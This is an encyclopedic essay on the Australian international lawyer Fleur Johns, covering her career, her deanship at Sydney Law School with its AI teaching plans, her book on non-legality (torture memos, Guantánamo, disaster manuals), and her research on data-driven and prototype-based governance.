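# Fleur Johns: an international lawyer's career and her turn to digital governance

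## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Fleur Johns is an Australian scholar of international law. She has been Dean and Head of School at the University of Sydney's law school, Sydney Law School, since February 2025, and spoke for the school in that role in the university's June 2026 article *Training lawyers for the age of AI*. She came from UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales), and some online biographies, such as the one at The Conversation, predate the move. She studies global governance, which is how states, international organisations, companies and others order affairs across borders, through law and other means. Over the past decade or so, much of her work has dealt with data and digital technology.

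### International law and its critics

International law consists of the rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another and the institutions that apply those rules. Most of it comes from the treaties states sign and from custom, which forms when states act consistently because they believe the law requires it. No world parliament enacts it, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented. So people argue far more about who makes international law, and whether it binds anyone, than they do about national laws such as traffic codes.

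All of that is public international law. Private international law determines which country's courts hear a dispute and which country's rules apply when the dispute involves more than one country, such as one between a Chilean mining company and a New York bank. Johns has taught both, and much of her early writing concerns private deals with public effects.

Critical international legal theorists study how legal argument makes some arrangements look natural, whom those arrangements serve, and what lawyers overlook, while most international lawyers spend their time working out what a rule requires. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi made a famous version of the critique in 1989. He argued that law cannot restrain states if it simply follows what they want, but that nobody can show where its authority comes from if it stands above what they want. Lawyers move between the two positions and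 can make a respectable case for opposite results, so the choice between those results is political. A common reply is that practitioners agree on what most rules mean most of the time, and that a refugee or a small state may have little to rely on except the doctrine the critics challenge.

### Melbourne and Harvard

Johns took a BA and an LLB, the standard first degree in law in Australia, at the University of Melbourne, with first-class honours in law. UNSW Sydney's 2024 profile, *Professor Fleur Johns*, lists Melbourne prizes for contracts in 1990 and current international legal problems in 1994. One of her first articles, "The Invisibility of the Transnational Corporation", was on international law and legal theory, and she has continued to write about companies since. UNSW dates the article to 1994, while her present university dates it to 1995.

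She then completed an LLM, a one-year postgraduate law degree, at Harvard Law School in 1996. A Robert Gordon Menzies Scholarship, which supports Australians in graduate study at Harvard, helped pay for it. She won the Laylin Prize, a Harvard award for student writing on international law, and her LLM classmates elected her to speak at their graduation.

She received her doctorate, also from Harvard, in 2003. It was an SJD (Doctor of Juridical Science), a research degree in law that ends in a long thesis, much like a PhD. It is very different from the JD, the professional degree that most American lawyers take. Her profiles at Sydney and UNSW don't include the title or subject of her thesis, and neither does *Fleur Johns*, her page at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

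In a 2004 article in *Global Governance*, Johns argued that modern habits of mind shape how people see globalisation as much as economics and technology do. The habits she meant were writing constitutions, ranking and charting things, and fearing whatever resists such treatment. To support her argument, she compared recent accounts of global governance with material from the sixteenth century. The article is critical theory in the sense above because it examines how experts see things more than the rules they apply.

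### Project finance in New York

Before teaching, Johns was admitted to the New York Bar and worked in New York as a corporate lawyer, specialising in project finance for Latin America. The University of Sydney's *Professor Fleur Johns appointed as Head of School and Dean* (2024) gives her time in legal practice as six years, and the university's *Professor Fleur Johns returns to lead Sydney Law School* (2025) adds that she regularly took on pro bono work. Six years would fill most of the time between her LLM in 1996 and an academic post that began in about 2003, so she probably wrote part of her doctorate while working as a lawyer.

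Project finance is a way of paying for something large, such as a power station, a pipeline or a toll road. The sponsors set up a new company that owns the project and little else. Banks lend to that company and expect repayment from the project's income, with limited claims on the sponsors if it fails. Because the lenders have little to fall back on, they want contracts that settle in advance who pays if construction runs late, what price the state electricity company will pay for power, and what happens if the government changes its tax rules. One deal can produce dozens of contracts. The parties often choose New York or English law for the loan documents, wherever the project is, and send their disputes to private arbitrators.

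A set of private contracts can settle, for twenty years or more, matters that a legislature might have expected to decide. This became one of Johns's academic subjects. She published "Performing Power" (2007), on "the deal" and corporate rule; "Performing Party Autonomy" (2008), whose title refers to the freedom of contracting parties to choose the law that governs their contract; and "Financing as Governance" (2011). She has also taught a course on international project finance.

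Outside her finance work, Johns was rapporteur, the person who writes up the proceedings, for a 1999 expert consultation on protected areas held by the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office and a Harvard research centre. Her interest in how humanitarian agencies work therefore predates her book on their digital tools by some twenty years.

### Sydney, then UNSW

Johns was probably first appointed at the University of Sydney in 2003 or 2004, though her profiles do not give the date. She said in 2024 that she had spent the first ten years of her academic career there, and she became a professor at UNSW in 2014. UNSW also lists her on the management committee of the Refugee Advice and Casework Service, a legal centre in Sydney, from 2003.

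At Sydney she became Co-Director of the Sydney Centre for International Law. She helped edit the *Leiden Journal of International Law* from 2005 to 2013, for half that time as joint articles editor with the Netherlands-based scholar Wouter Werner. She wrote submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries on marriage equality, national security and the character test for migrants. From 2005 to 2013 she worked part-time, at roughly half to three-fifths of a full load, which is relevant to any count of her publications from those years.

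Two projects from the end of this period led to books. In 2009 she received a university fellowship for research titled "Teeming voids: the non-legal in public international law", evidently a forerunner of her 2013 book on what lawyers treat as outside the law. From 2011 to 2013 she led a study of law in the Mekong River basin with Philip Hirsch, Ben Boer and Ben Saul, funded by a grant of A$300,000 from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a government funding body.

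At UNSW she was Associate Dean (Research) from 2016 to 2019 and launched a new research strategy for the law faculty. Her grants from this time show a turn towards data. In 2015 she received A$30,000 from a cyber security centre for work on data analytics and global governance. By 2018 she was leading a three-year ARC project, "Data Science in Humanitarianism", worth A$511,496, with the UNSW computer scientist Wayne Wobcke and David Nelken, a law professor at King's College London.

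The largest award was an individual one, an ARC Future Fellowship of A$951,471 to Johns for "Diplomatic Knowledge, Disasters and the Future of International Legal Order". These fellowships fund a mid-career researcher to pursue one project for about four years. Hers ran from 2021 to 2024 according to UNSW's grant list, or to 2025 according to the biography on the same page. Her articles from those years include one on disasters in international law (2023) and one on the law of diplomatic relations (2024).

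### Honours and visiting posts

In 2019–20 Johns was a member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS), an independent research centre where scholars work on their own projects without teaching duties. Her project was about how bodies such as the United Nations use digital data and data science in humanitarian work, and how this might affect legal and political relations. According to the IAS, she planned to concentrate on how ways of picturing a "population" were changing. She turned down a Fulbright award, which funds academic exchange with the United States, for the same year.

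The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, whose existing fellows choose new ones for distinction in their fields, elected Johns a Fellow in 2020. She served as its International Secretary from 2022 to 2024.

Johns was elected to the Board of Editors of the *American Journal of International Law* in 2018 and again in 2022. The American Society of International Law publishes the journal, which is among the most prominent in the field. Because Johns is a critical theorist, her seat on the board suggests that the mainstream takes her work seriously. She has also joined the boards of two journals outside international law, *Technology and Regulation* (2019) and *Science, Technology & Human Values* (2022).

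The University of Sydney's *Professor Fleur Johns*, her current profile, lists six visiting posts:

| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Birkbeck College, University of London | Leverhulme Trust Visiting Fellow |
| January 2014 | University of Toronto Faculty of Law | Distinguished Visiting Professor |
| September–October 2015 | European University Institute, Florence | Visiting Fellow |
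| January–February 2017 | London School of Economics (LSE), Department of Law | Shimizu Visiting Professor |
| 2021–24 | University of Gothenburg, School of Business, Economics and Law | Visiting Professor |
| September–October 2024 | Edinburgh Law School | Dean's Fellowship |

Johns applied for the Florence fellowship and was invited to take up the others. The profile lists no research project for any of them, though she had an obvious research connection to Toronto. Between 2012 and 2015 she took part in a Canadian study of planning by contract in public-private projects, which Mariana Valverde helped to lead from the University of Toronto. Johns and Valverde later wrote together about infrastructure.

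### Books

Johns has published six books, four that she wrote or co-wrote and two that she edited.

- *International Legal Personality* (2010), edited.
- *Events: The Force of International Law* (2011, or 2010 in UNSW's list), edited with Richard Joyce and Sundhya Pahuja.
- *Non-Legality in International Law: Unruly Law* (2013).
- *The Mekong: A Socio-Legal Approach to River Basin Development* (2016), with Ben Boer, Philip Hirsch, Ben Saul and Natalia Scurrah.
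- *#Help: Digital Humanitarianism and the Remaking of International Order* (2023).
- *Connection in a Divided World: Rethinking "Community" in International Law* (2024).

Her Sydney profile lists a seventh book, *Global Governance by Data: Infrastructures of Algorithmic Rule*, as forthcoming from Cambridge University Press. She edited it with Gavin Sullivan and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits her with four books, and a UNSW biography from early 2024 with five. All these counts include the edited volumes, and they differ only because they date from different times.

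### Dean of Sydney Law School

In March 2024, the University of Sydney announced that Johns would succeed Simon Bronitt as dean of its law school. Rita Shackel ran the school until Johns arrived. When she started, Johns spoke mostly about collaboration and wider access for students and staff.

The University of Sydney Law School's *Strategic Plan 2026–28*, launched in April 2026 after a year of consultation, is more specific. It commits the school to more clinical teaching, in which students help real clients under supervision, and to a pilot campus clinic where law and social science students would work together on the surrounding community's unmet needs for legal advice and social support. The school also promises faster feedback, more Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students and staff, and help for researchers applying for grants. A new advisory council of alumni and partners will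 comment on progress. The plan refers to "measurable improvement" by 2028 but sets no numerical targets and leaves the detail to separate implementation plans, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the school has succeeded.

Artificial intelligence comes first among the plan's teaching initiatives. The school intends to teach "critical AI literacy" in its core curriculum and to give all students equal access to suitable tools. The school had already begun this work. In January 2026 Harvey (2026), which sells AI software to lawyers, announced that staff and students at Sydney and at the University of Technology Sydney would get its platform from February. Johns said the arrangement would let students try real legal uses while they developed "critical judgment about AI's limitations". The school has also renewed the Colin Phegan Lectureship, a donor-funded post, and appointed Sergio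 Sulmicelli, who studies AI and constitutional rights, to it for three years.

Johns and Kevin Walton, the school's associate dean for education, made the public case for all this in *AI Won't Kill the Law Degree. It Will Redefine It* (2026), an opinion piece for *The Sydney Morning Herald*. They were responding to a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Johns and Walton argued that law degrees train people in judgment, negotiation, ethical reasoning and the design of institutions, and that these abilities become more valuable as automation spreads. They wrote that graduates should understand how generative AI handles language and where that differs from human reasoning. Graduates should also be able to explain who funds and governs AI development and what energy, water and minerals it uses, judge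 where AI tools help in practice, and work out who must check and disclose what. Most important, in their view, is the ability to work with people who have different expertise.

The piece presents some of Johns's research to newspaper readers. It warns that machine learning and social learning, including the learning of stereotypes, often reinforce each other, a subject close to that of an article she wrote with the sociologist Marion Fourcade in 2020. The interest in who pays for AI, and through what corporate structures, fits her background as a project finance lawyer.

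The weakest part of Johns and Walton's argument is a list of things that AI "cannot" do, such as weighing precedent with deep contextual understanding and developing legal ideas that go beyond existing know-how. They cite no tests for it, and AI capabilities are changing too quickly for such a list to be reliable. Much of their argument doesn't depend on the list, since someone has to answer for a legal opinion and decide who controls the technology, however good the software gets. The Harvey arrangement is also a little at odds with their advice that law schools should encourage "critical comparison rather than brand loyalty". Students can compare only the tools they have, and Harvey has an evident commercial interest in future lawyers knowing its product.

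Even if legal training is valuable, it is unclear how many trained lawyers firms will hire. Robbie (2026) reported in *‘The million-dollar question’*, an article for the trade publication *Lawyers Weekly*, that the leading Australian firm MinterEllison had cut its graduate intake from 104 to 72 and had explicitly linked the cut to AI. The school's plan includes a pilot careers programme and promises to show students a wider range of work in the public and private sectors.

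## How lawyers make what lies outside the law

In *Non-Legality in International Law* (2013), her first book as sole author, Johns argues that international lawyers make non-law as well as law in their ordinary work. A lawyer who advises that a treaty covers one situation implies that it does not cover another, and a scholar who calls a question political is telling other lawyers to leave it alone. Johns uses the term "non-legality" for whatever lawyers place outside, before, against or beyond law in this way.

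Johns argues that international lawyers tend to give their law a proper time, place and subject matter. To do that, they have to describe other things as coming before or after it, lying above or below it, or standing against it. They then treat those things as if lawyers had little to do with them, although her cases usually involve plenty of rules, contracts and legally empowered officials. She argues that the line between law and what lies outside it matters politically because it affects what people think law can change and where they look when they want to change something.

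Her opening example is Philip Alston's 2010 report on targeted killing. Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on extrajudicial executions, wrote that states known to have killed selected people, often with drones, had not published their policies, and that this left an "accountability vacuum". He wanted them to name the rules they relied on, set out their safeguards and publish the number of civilians killed. Johns replied that law probably fills this vacuum. CIA staff work under contracts, and American, Russian and Israeli officials were using powers the law had given them. Software and intellectual property rights also shape what a drone operator can do. In her view, Alston passed over most of this because he was looking for courts. She added that his remedy did not address his worry that operators far from the target would develop a "Playstation mentality".

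This is a little hard on Alston, because his word was "accountability", and an employment contract at the CIA gives a dead bystander's family no grounds to sue. Johns also writes that the vacuum is "presumably" full of law, so she is inferring that the contracts exist and hasn't examined them. She says it may be too early to call the report a strategic failure. Still, knowing which official approves a strike, and under what power, helps a campaigner more than knowing only that there is a gap.

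### Five kinds, and the torture memos

Johns sorts non-legalities into five kinds, each with its own chapter and case. The definitions here follow a review of the book in the *Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy*.

| Kind | How lawyers see the thing | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Illegality | Forbidden by international law, or defying it | The US torture memos |
| Extra-legality | Outside international law | Guantánamo Bay |
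| Pre- and post-legality | Before international law operates, or in its wake | Transnational financing deals |
| Supra-legality | Beyond law's grasp or comprehension | Climate science |
| Infra-legality | Too marginal, natural or incidental to notice directly | Dead bodies after disasters |

The middle column is about lawyers' perceptions. Two lawyers can put the same thing in different rows, which caused some trouble with reviewers.

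The torture memos are opinions in which US government lawyers read the ban on torture very narrowly after the attacks of September 2001. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *The Black Flag*, describes one that counted physical pain as torture only if it was as severe as the pain that accompanies death, organ failure or serious loss of bodily function. Calling this illegal is not simple, because illegality is hard to pin down in international law. Julien Pieret (2014) explains why in a review of Johns's book in the *Revue québécoise de droit international*. Much of international law is custom, so a state that breaks a rule may be trying to change it, and the breach can become lawful if other states acquiesce. How lawyers frame a breach therefore affects what happens to the rule.

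Johns studied how international lawyers framed the torture memos, and Pieret lists four responses that Johns found. Some hoped that courts and lawyers would put things right. Some corrected the memos' reasoning. Others expected the memo writers to return to the professional community. A fourth group called for better ethics and more distance from politicians and generals. Pieret sees a frightened profession that treated an attack on the torture ban as an attack on international law itself. None of the four responses blames ordinary legal technique, although the memo writers used a good deal of it.

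### Guantánamo Bay

When lawyers call something illegal, they still treat it as part of normal legal business, in which people break rules and other people object. By contrast, they use "extra-legal" to mean that the normal rules do not apply to it. The standard example is the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay.

The camp is on a US naval base in Cuba and took its first prisoners from Afghanistan in January 2002. Gregory explains that under the lease, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" while the United States has complete jurisdiction. The Bush administration expected this to block habeas corpus petitions, in which a prisoner asks a judge to decide whether a detention is lawful. It also denied al-Qaeda prisoners the protection of the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the treatment of people in war. The British judge Johan Steyn called the camp a "legal black hole" in a 2003 lecture, and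 the phrase became widely used. Mary Anne Franks placed the camps between "the rule of law and utter lawlessness" in *Guantanamo Forever*, her review of a 2005 book about an earlier lawsuit over the base.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben supplied a theory for this picture. He started from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the emergency in which normal law stops applying. Agamben argued that modern governments have made the exception a regular way of ruling, leaving the people caught in it with "bare life", biological existence without legal or political standing.

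In *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, Johns (2005) argued that the detention camp was an extreme case of legal classification, in which rules were overtaking the exception. The exception, in Schmitt's sense, requires someone to make a decision that no rule can make for them. Johns read the public records and officials' descriptions of their work, and found people avoiding the experience of making such a decision wherever they could.

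Her best example is Gordon England, the Secretary of the Navy, who had to decide which prisoners to release, transfer or keep, but spoke as if the procedure made the decision. The *Netherlands Journal* review reproduces some of her quotations from him. "We have set up a process, we're following that process," he said of the Combatant Status Review Tribunals, the military panels that reviewed whether each prisoner was an enemy combatant. He also talked about data, guidelines and what a reasonable person would conclude.

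Gregory quotes Johns's thesis, calls it "exactly right", and supplies more evidence for it. Government lawyers argued that the base was outside the United States, so that prisoners could not petition American courts. They also argued that it was inside, so that the federal torture statute, which applied only to acts abroad, would not cover it. Gregory also cites a Seton Hall Law School analysis of the government's written findings on the prisoners. According to those findings, 55% had committed no hostile act against the United States or its allies, and only 8% were al-Qaeda fighters. The prisoners had a procedure, but it did very little for them. Evidence that someone was an enemy combatant could include a Casio watch, since a bomber might use one as a timer.

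If the camp already has too much law of the wrong sort, rather than too little, another layer of procedure may just give officials something else to cite. Johns therefore wanted critics to do more than insist on the rules. She wanted a "renewed, diffuse sense of the exception within law", in which everyone who classifies a prisoner is making a decision that the rules leave open, and should face it as their own. For this she had to separate Schmitt's idea of decision from his attachment to the state and its ruler. John Parry (2014), reviewing the book for *Law & Society Review*, calls its version a bold rereading.

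This argument is bold, but it is not much use to a prisoner. Someone who wants to leave Guantánamo needs a judge who can order their release, and no court can enforce an official's sense of responsibility. The lawyers who insisted on the rules won in the US Supreme Court, which held in 2004 that federal courts could hear the prisoners' petitions and in 2008 that the constitution guaranteed them that right. But the government set up the review tribunals within days of the 2004 ruling, and the camp outlasted both judgments. According to Pieret, Johns finds it persistently difficult in the book to tell how well any of the legal challenges worked.

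Agamben is also harder to refute than the lawyers who talked about black holes. He placed the exception neither inside nor outside the legal order, but in a zone where the two blur, and a camp full of procedure that protects nobody could fit that description. Gregory evidently thinks it does, because he endorses Johns and then describes the prisoners' arrival as their reduction to bare life. He borrows a phrase from the legal scholar Christiane Wilke, who called the camp "a place of rightlessness" in a setting that was not lawless. That seems about right, and on that reading Johns better explains how the camp ran, while Agamben fairly describes what it did to people.

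Johns also objects to how the black-hole view portrays the prisoners. People who see only a lawless zone tend to see the detainees only as powerless victims. As the *Netherlands Journal* review explains, she asks readers to see them also as people acting within an extensive set of rules.

### Deals and companies

Pre-legality and post-legality refer to time, and they suggest continuity with law, whereas extra-legality suggests a break from it. Johns takes her case from project finance, the field she had practised in.

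In *Performing Party Autonomy*, a companion to her 2007 article "Performing Power", Johns (2008) notes that supporters and critics of the parties' freedom to choose their law and their court both imagine a company that stands back from the available laws, weighs them up and picks one. The supporters find that efficient, while the critics worry that private firms are taking over a power that belongs to elected governments. Both groups see regulation as coming before or after the choice, and neither examines the act of choosing.

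Johns wrote that this picture sat "rather uneasily with this writer's experience of legal practice". She doesn't link the article to her years in New York any further than that, and nothing in it suggests that she left practice because of what she saw there. She drew on that experience to describe "the deal", a term practitioners use for all the contracts, permits, loans, insurance policies, credit ratings, construction plans and national political agendas that make up a financing, as well as the professional identities of the people working on it.

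Johns argues that choices made inside a deal are "overdetermined", meaning that many pressures shape them at once and no single party's preference accounts for the result. She also argues that these choices follow patterns, which distribute money and power and so deserve as much scrutiny as the official rules on party autonomy. In an invented example, a borrower might "choose" New York law because the last deal's documents used it, the lenders' lawyers know it and the rating agency expects it. The contract would record this as the borrower's free decision. Johns draws support from American legal realists of the early twentieth century, especially Walter Wheeler Cook, who was interested in how private parties in effect legislate for themselves.

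If many norms already apply to a deal, that changes the long-running argument about whether companies should be able to choose merchant custom over the law of any state, because much of the governing has happened before anyone asks the question. The title of her 2011 article, "Financing as Governance", makes a similar point.

The book's chapter on deals draws more directly on her practice, which makes Pieret uneasy. Johns says she gathered the material haphazardly, and Pieret would have liked her to discuss the ethics of turning professional work into research data and how reliable that data is. His concern is fair, since readers cannot check one lawyer's memory of confidential negotiations, but it is also hard to see how an outsider could have observed them.

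Johns has remained interested in how lawyers see companies. In a 2021 interview with the Hungarian magazine Mandiner, she said that international lawyers have tended to view corporations indirectly, in three ways. They treat them as something like citizens, whom a state protects and supervises, as stand-ins for the state, which take over its work through contracting out, or as models of agility for international organisations to copy. In her view, companies have gained authority because they stay in the background in this way. She called her 1994 article on their "invisibility", which she wrote as an undergraduate, "not my strongest work".

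### Climate science and the dead

The last two kinds are supra-legality, which covers what lawyers think is too large or difficult for law to take in, and infra-legality, which covers what they think is too small or ordinary to bother with.

To study supra-legality, Johns read what lawyers had written about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body founded in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Lawyers generally classed its work as science, or sometimes politics, and considered law separate from both. According to Pieret, Johns was less interested in whether they had the boundary right than in how believing in it affected their work. She also points out that international lawyers look for rules to restrain the global economy that drives climate change, even though they spent decades helping to spread and normalise that economy.

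The infra-legality chapter is about a field manual on handling dead bodies after disasters. The Red Cross movement, the World Health Organization and the Pan American Health Organization produced it, and relief workers used it after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. It isn't legally binding, so an international lawyer might never read it. Johns asked how the manual treats the dead, and how the dead affect the authority of the international organizations that offer to manage them. She found that it presents bodies largely as carriers of information that national and international agencies should collect and control. The manual's official aim is to help restore order. Johns argues that the old order often helped to cause the catastrophe, and that the deadliest natural disasters tend to strike countries with a colonial past.

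Pieret thinks this is by far the most original chapter, and it may also be the most convincing. With Guantánamo, Johns had to persuade people that a famous place was not what they thought. In this chapter, she noticed that a technical document was settling questions about families, states and foreign agencies. Infra-legality is also the kind she later applied to digital tools.

### What the reviewers said

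Most reviewers admired the book. Parry found it "as successful as it is ambitious" and thought it could make international lawyers less anxious and more willing to experiment. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, David Kennedy of Harvard praised it for cautioning against the wish that all would be well if only law were "brought to bear". Kennedy is not neutral, since Johns builds on his work.

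The *Leiden Journal of International Law* ran a set of reviews called "Reading *Unruly Law*", which grew out of a July 2013 panel in Vancouver with Johns, Mariana Valverde, Richard Joyce and James Stewart. Joyce's contribution, *Law's Outside* (2014), treats the book as a test of how far law has boundaries and what critique can achieve. Joyce called the book novel and compelling. The setting was friendly, since he had edited an earlier book with Johns and she had helped edit the journal until 2013.

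Pieret is the most critical of them. He admires the book's courage but complains that Johns cites so many theorists, from Freud to Deleuze, that it verges on name-dropping. He doubts that she can call her method "quasi-ethnographic" when she relied almost entirely on documents and did no interviews or observation. He expects students to find the book largely inaccessible and most international lawyers to ignore it.

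Pieret's most serious objection is to the distinctions between the five kinds. Johns says several times that a case could have gone in a different chapter. The torture memos and Guantánamo could both illustrate pre- or post-legal choices, the IPCC's work could count as pre-legal, and the manual could count as extra-legal. Pieret asks why Johns draws such fine distinctions if every kind can turn up in every case.

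Johns had partly answered this in her introduction. She says there that her cases "remain largely dissimilar" and that lawyers do quite different things in each. She claims only that they share the habit of marking out a proper domain for international law. Parry takes the overlaps as deliberate and treats the kinds as a set of tools. This defence works because the kinds describe how lawyers see things, and lawyers disagree. But it makes Pieret's complaint about method more pressing. If one lawyer sees a camp as extra-legal and another sees the same camp as a string of pre-legal choices, someone has to find out which lawyers hold each view and how often, and Johns's reading of selected texts cannot settle that.

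The *Netherlands Journal* review is warmer and raises a different problem. If lawyers redraw the boundary of their subject, there will still be things outside it, and some people may not want to be inside. The review compares Johns with the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who pays more attention to why any legal order has limits. It points out that people say "that's not law" for different reasons, such as to defend a political value, protect their discipline or leave a question of fact to somebody else. Johns does little to separate these reasons.

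### Does the idea explain anything?

Johns's descriptions can be accurate without explaining why events happened. Gregory agreed that the Guantánamo camp was an excess of law, but asked what was driving the excess. He attributed it partly to a fight between government departments, with Defense and Justice on one side and State on the other, both citing precedents. He also attributed it to the determination of the president and his closest advisers to hold and interrogate prisoners who could claim no rights. On this account, lawyers provided the means to act on a political motive.

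Officials chose Guantánamo for the camp because they thought no federal district court had jurisdiction over it. They passed over the US bases on Midway and Wake because those islands fell within the federal court district of Hawaii. Without that legal reasoning, the camp would probably have been somewhere else or run differently. Johns's claim that legal work produces what lies outside the law is therefore a sound but incomplete explanation in the case of government lawyers.

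Johns has less evidence for her claim about the other lawyers, the scholars and campaigners who called the camp a black hole. She thinks that describing it this way narrowed what seemed possible. To show that, she would need cases in which critics missed a workable option because they believed there was no law to use. The Supreme Court victories suggest that the black-hole view did not stop people from litigating effectively. The climate chapter has the same problem, since lawyers might have written about the IPCC in much the same way whatever they believed about the limits of law.

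The disaster manual would be the easiest case to test. Relief workers in Haiti had access to it, so a researcher could compare places where teams followed it with places where they did not, and ask families whether they learned where their relatives were buried.

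## From dams to data: how governing changes when it runs on prototypes

Johns began to study digital technology because of her research on dams in the Mekong River basin, as she explained to Louis Ravn, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, in an interview for *Digital Humanitarianism* (2024). Her team of lawyers and political geographers had noticed that people in the region were arguing about dams in technical language. In other countries, they might have gone to court or parliament over who was losing land and resources. In the Mekong countries, political obstacles made that difficult or legal claims were hard to bring, so people argued about finance and scientific models instead.

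The Mekong runs through six countries, from the Tibetan Plateau to its delta in Vietnam. A dam can trap the silt that replenishes the delta and block fish on their way upstream to spawn, so a dam in Laos can deprive people in Cambodia or Vietnam of food or land. Under a 1995 agreement, the four countries of the lower basin have to consult one another before building on the main river, but none of them can veto a neighbour's dam. A government that objects needs evidence of harm, and before the dam exists, much of that evidence has to come from a model.

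The team's 2016 book, *The Mekong*, takes a socio-legal approach, which means studying how people use law or get around it, as well as the rules themselves. Johns knew about finance from legal practice, but the models of sediment and fish migration made her ask how modellers allow for uncertainty. That question led her to the algorithms they use to do this, and then to more than ten years of work on digital technology in aid and development.

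The dam models also fit Johns's idea of infra-legality, since lawyers could easily overlook them. She told Ravn that legal norms often move from the usual documents and settings into other formats and back. For example, a forecast of how many fish will get past a dam could become a condition in the developer's contract with the state. Villagers who wanted to contest that condition would need both a fish biologist and a lawyer.

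### Lists, satellites and iris scans

One of her first articles on the new subject, "Global Governance through the Pairing of List and Algorithm", came out online in 2015. UNSW's list of publications by Johns and her project team dates the printed version to 2016. A made-up example suggests why the pairing might interest a lawyer. A no-fly list divides travellers into those who are on it and those who are not, and a court can ask who added a name. An algorithm can rank everyone else by how closely they resemble the people on the list, and change the ranking whenever new data arrive. Someone could then face extra checks at every airport without being on the list, and would have no entry to challenge.

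"Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law" (2017) examines what Johns calls sensing practices, the work of detecting and verifying things in the world. Her two main examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, which uses iris scans to record refugees. The legal theorist Maks Del Mar, in *Introduction to Symposium on Fleur Johns*, explains that Johns looked for power among people whom international lawyers seldom notice, such as a lead researcher on nuclear safeguards at a German institute. She also looked at officials who may treat refugees differently if they believe that a machine can't make a mistake. In her view, sensing practices spread inequality as they help to sustain international law.

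The "sensible" in the title comes from the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who argued that a political order determines what people can see and hear, and whose speech counts. Grégoire Mallard (2017), in *Rules and Monitoring Systems*, praised Johns for combining such abstract theory with a study of everyday bureaucratic power.

Another respondent, Keith Culver, wrote *Sensing Possibility in International Law* (2017) from the perspective of analytical legal theory, which asks what makes something law or a legal system. He conceded that this school had long neglected international law and thought Johns's analysis could help correct this. But he was less convinced by her global scale. Johns wrote of a global "sensorium", a shared apparatus of perception, while Culver's reply, according to Del Mar, favours looking at regional ones, such as those of Greater London or Greater Paris. Johns's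 own examples give him some support. UNHCR's scanners affect the refugees it registers, but a nuclear inspector may never come across a scanner, so it isn't obvious that the scanners and the satellites belong to a single system.

### Plans and prototypes

Her most debated article on governing with data is a response to the American anthropologist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that modern states try to make their societies "legible". Officials draw maps, take censuses, fix people's surnames and standardise weights and measures, because they cannot tax, conscript or plan for a population they cannot read. This does damage when a powerful government mistakes its simplified picture for the real place and rebuilds the place to match. In the 1970s, for example, Tanzania moved millions of people into planned villages, where much of what farmers knew about their old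 land was useless. Scott advised planners to respect such practical knowledge, take small steps, prefer reversible changes and expect surprises.

In *From Planning to Prototypes* (2019), Johns argued that governments had since changed how they work, and that Scott's criticism now applied much less to them. She did the interviews and observation in 2015, and first presented the argument as a lecture at the LSE in February 2017. The article follows an "imaginary walk" across a busy junction in Jakarta that separates BAPPENAS, Indonesia's national planning ministry, from Pulse Lab Jakarta, which the ministry and the United Nations set up in 2012. The lab belongs to UN Global Pulse, an initiative that the Secretary-General's office started in 2009 to find uses for large digital datasets in development and emergencies.

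At BAPPENAS, officials gather information, decide what the country needs and write it into a plan that other ministries are supposed to follow. People who release prototypes start with incomplete information. Johns describes them as putting out "minimally viable policy mock-ups" and learning from what happens, a method they took from business. A census puts everyone into categories that officials chose in advance, whereas a lab takes whatever data it can get, often from companies that collected them for other reasons, and looks for patterns that nobody specified. A plan may set a five-year target, which officials can miss, but if a prototype disappoints, its makers can say they have learned something and try another version.

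Haze Gazer, one of the lab's own tools, shows how this works. Smoke from forest and peat fires regularly covers parts of Indonesia. GovInsider's *New tool tracks citizens’ behaviour during haze* describes a dashboard that combined satellite data on haze hotspots with social media posts, news reports and the government's complaints system. Officials could see where the haze was thickest and what people were saying about its effects on their health. The lab revised the prototype after feedback and launched the platform at the UN World Data Forum in January 2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Scaling up haze gazer*. The speed is impressive, but the tool only picks up the views of people who post, complain or get into the news, so it can miss people without phones who breathe the same smoke.

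Critics have usually said that planners ignore history, context, language and the people at the bottom. Johns thinks this criticism may have become less effective because a lab's staff can agree with all of it. They already want local detail, and they treat a complaint as information about what to change in the next version. The criticism then improves the product but leaves the inequality that prompted it unchanged. Johns asks why the politics and results of development work have changed so little, even though people with practical local knowledge, whom Scott wanted to bring into it, now seem closer to its centre.

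This is convincing about Scott, whose advice to take small, reversible steps closely resembles prototyping, but less so about critics who ask who chose the problem, who owns the data, and who bears the consequences when an experiment goes wrong. A lab's staff usually can't fix those things in the next version, because funders, companies and ministries have a say in them. Johns partly allows for this, writing that much of the critics' repertoire is not obsolete and that states continue to plan. She also claims a change in development practice "at all scales", but two offices in one city are thin evidence for that, even if she offers them as emblems rather than as a sample.

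### The plans behind the prototypes

The journal *Law and Critique* devoted a special issue to the article in 2022. Two contributors revisited Pulse Lab Jakarta's work and argued that Johns had separated the old style of governing from the new too sharply. They saw the lab's products as modules that attach to existing planning systems, like the attachments that turn a power tool into a drill or a screwdriver. The products let those systems do new things but are no use on their own.

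They found a good example in a scenario that Robert Kirkpatrick, director of UN Global Pulse, wrote in 2010 to show what its technology might do. In his imagined food crisis, UN food security indicators show the first signs of trouble in some regions. Months later, software detects a sharp rise in food prices, more online questions about the price of fertiliser and a change in how people use their phones. Staff text local teachers, asking them to watch for girls dropping out of school. The government sends a team to survey households, and extra food vouchers and school meals follow. The software is new, but someone had to plan and pay for the indicators, schools, survey team and voucher scheme long before the crisis.

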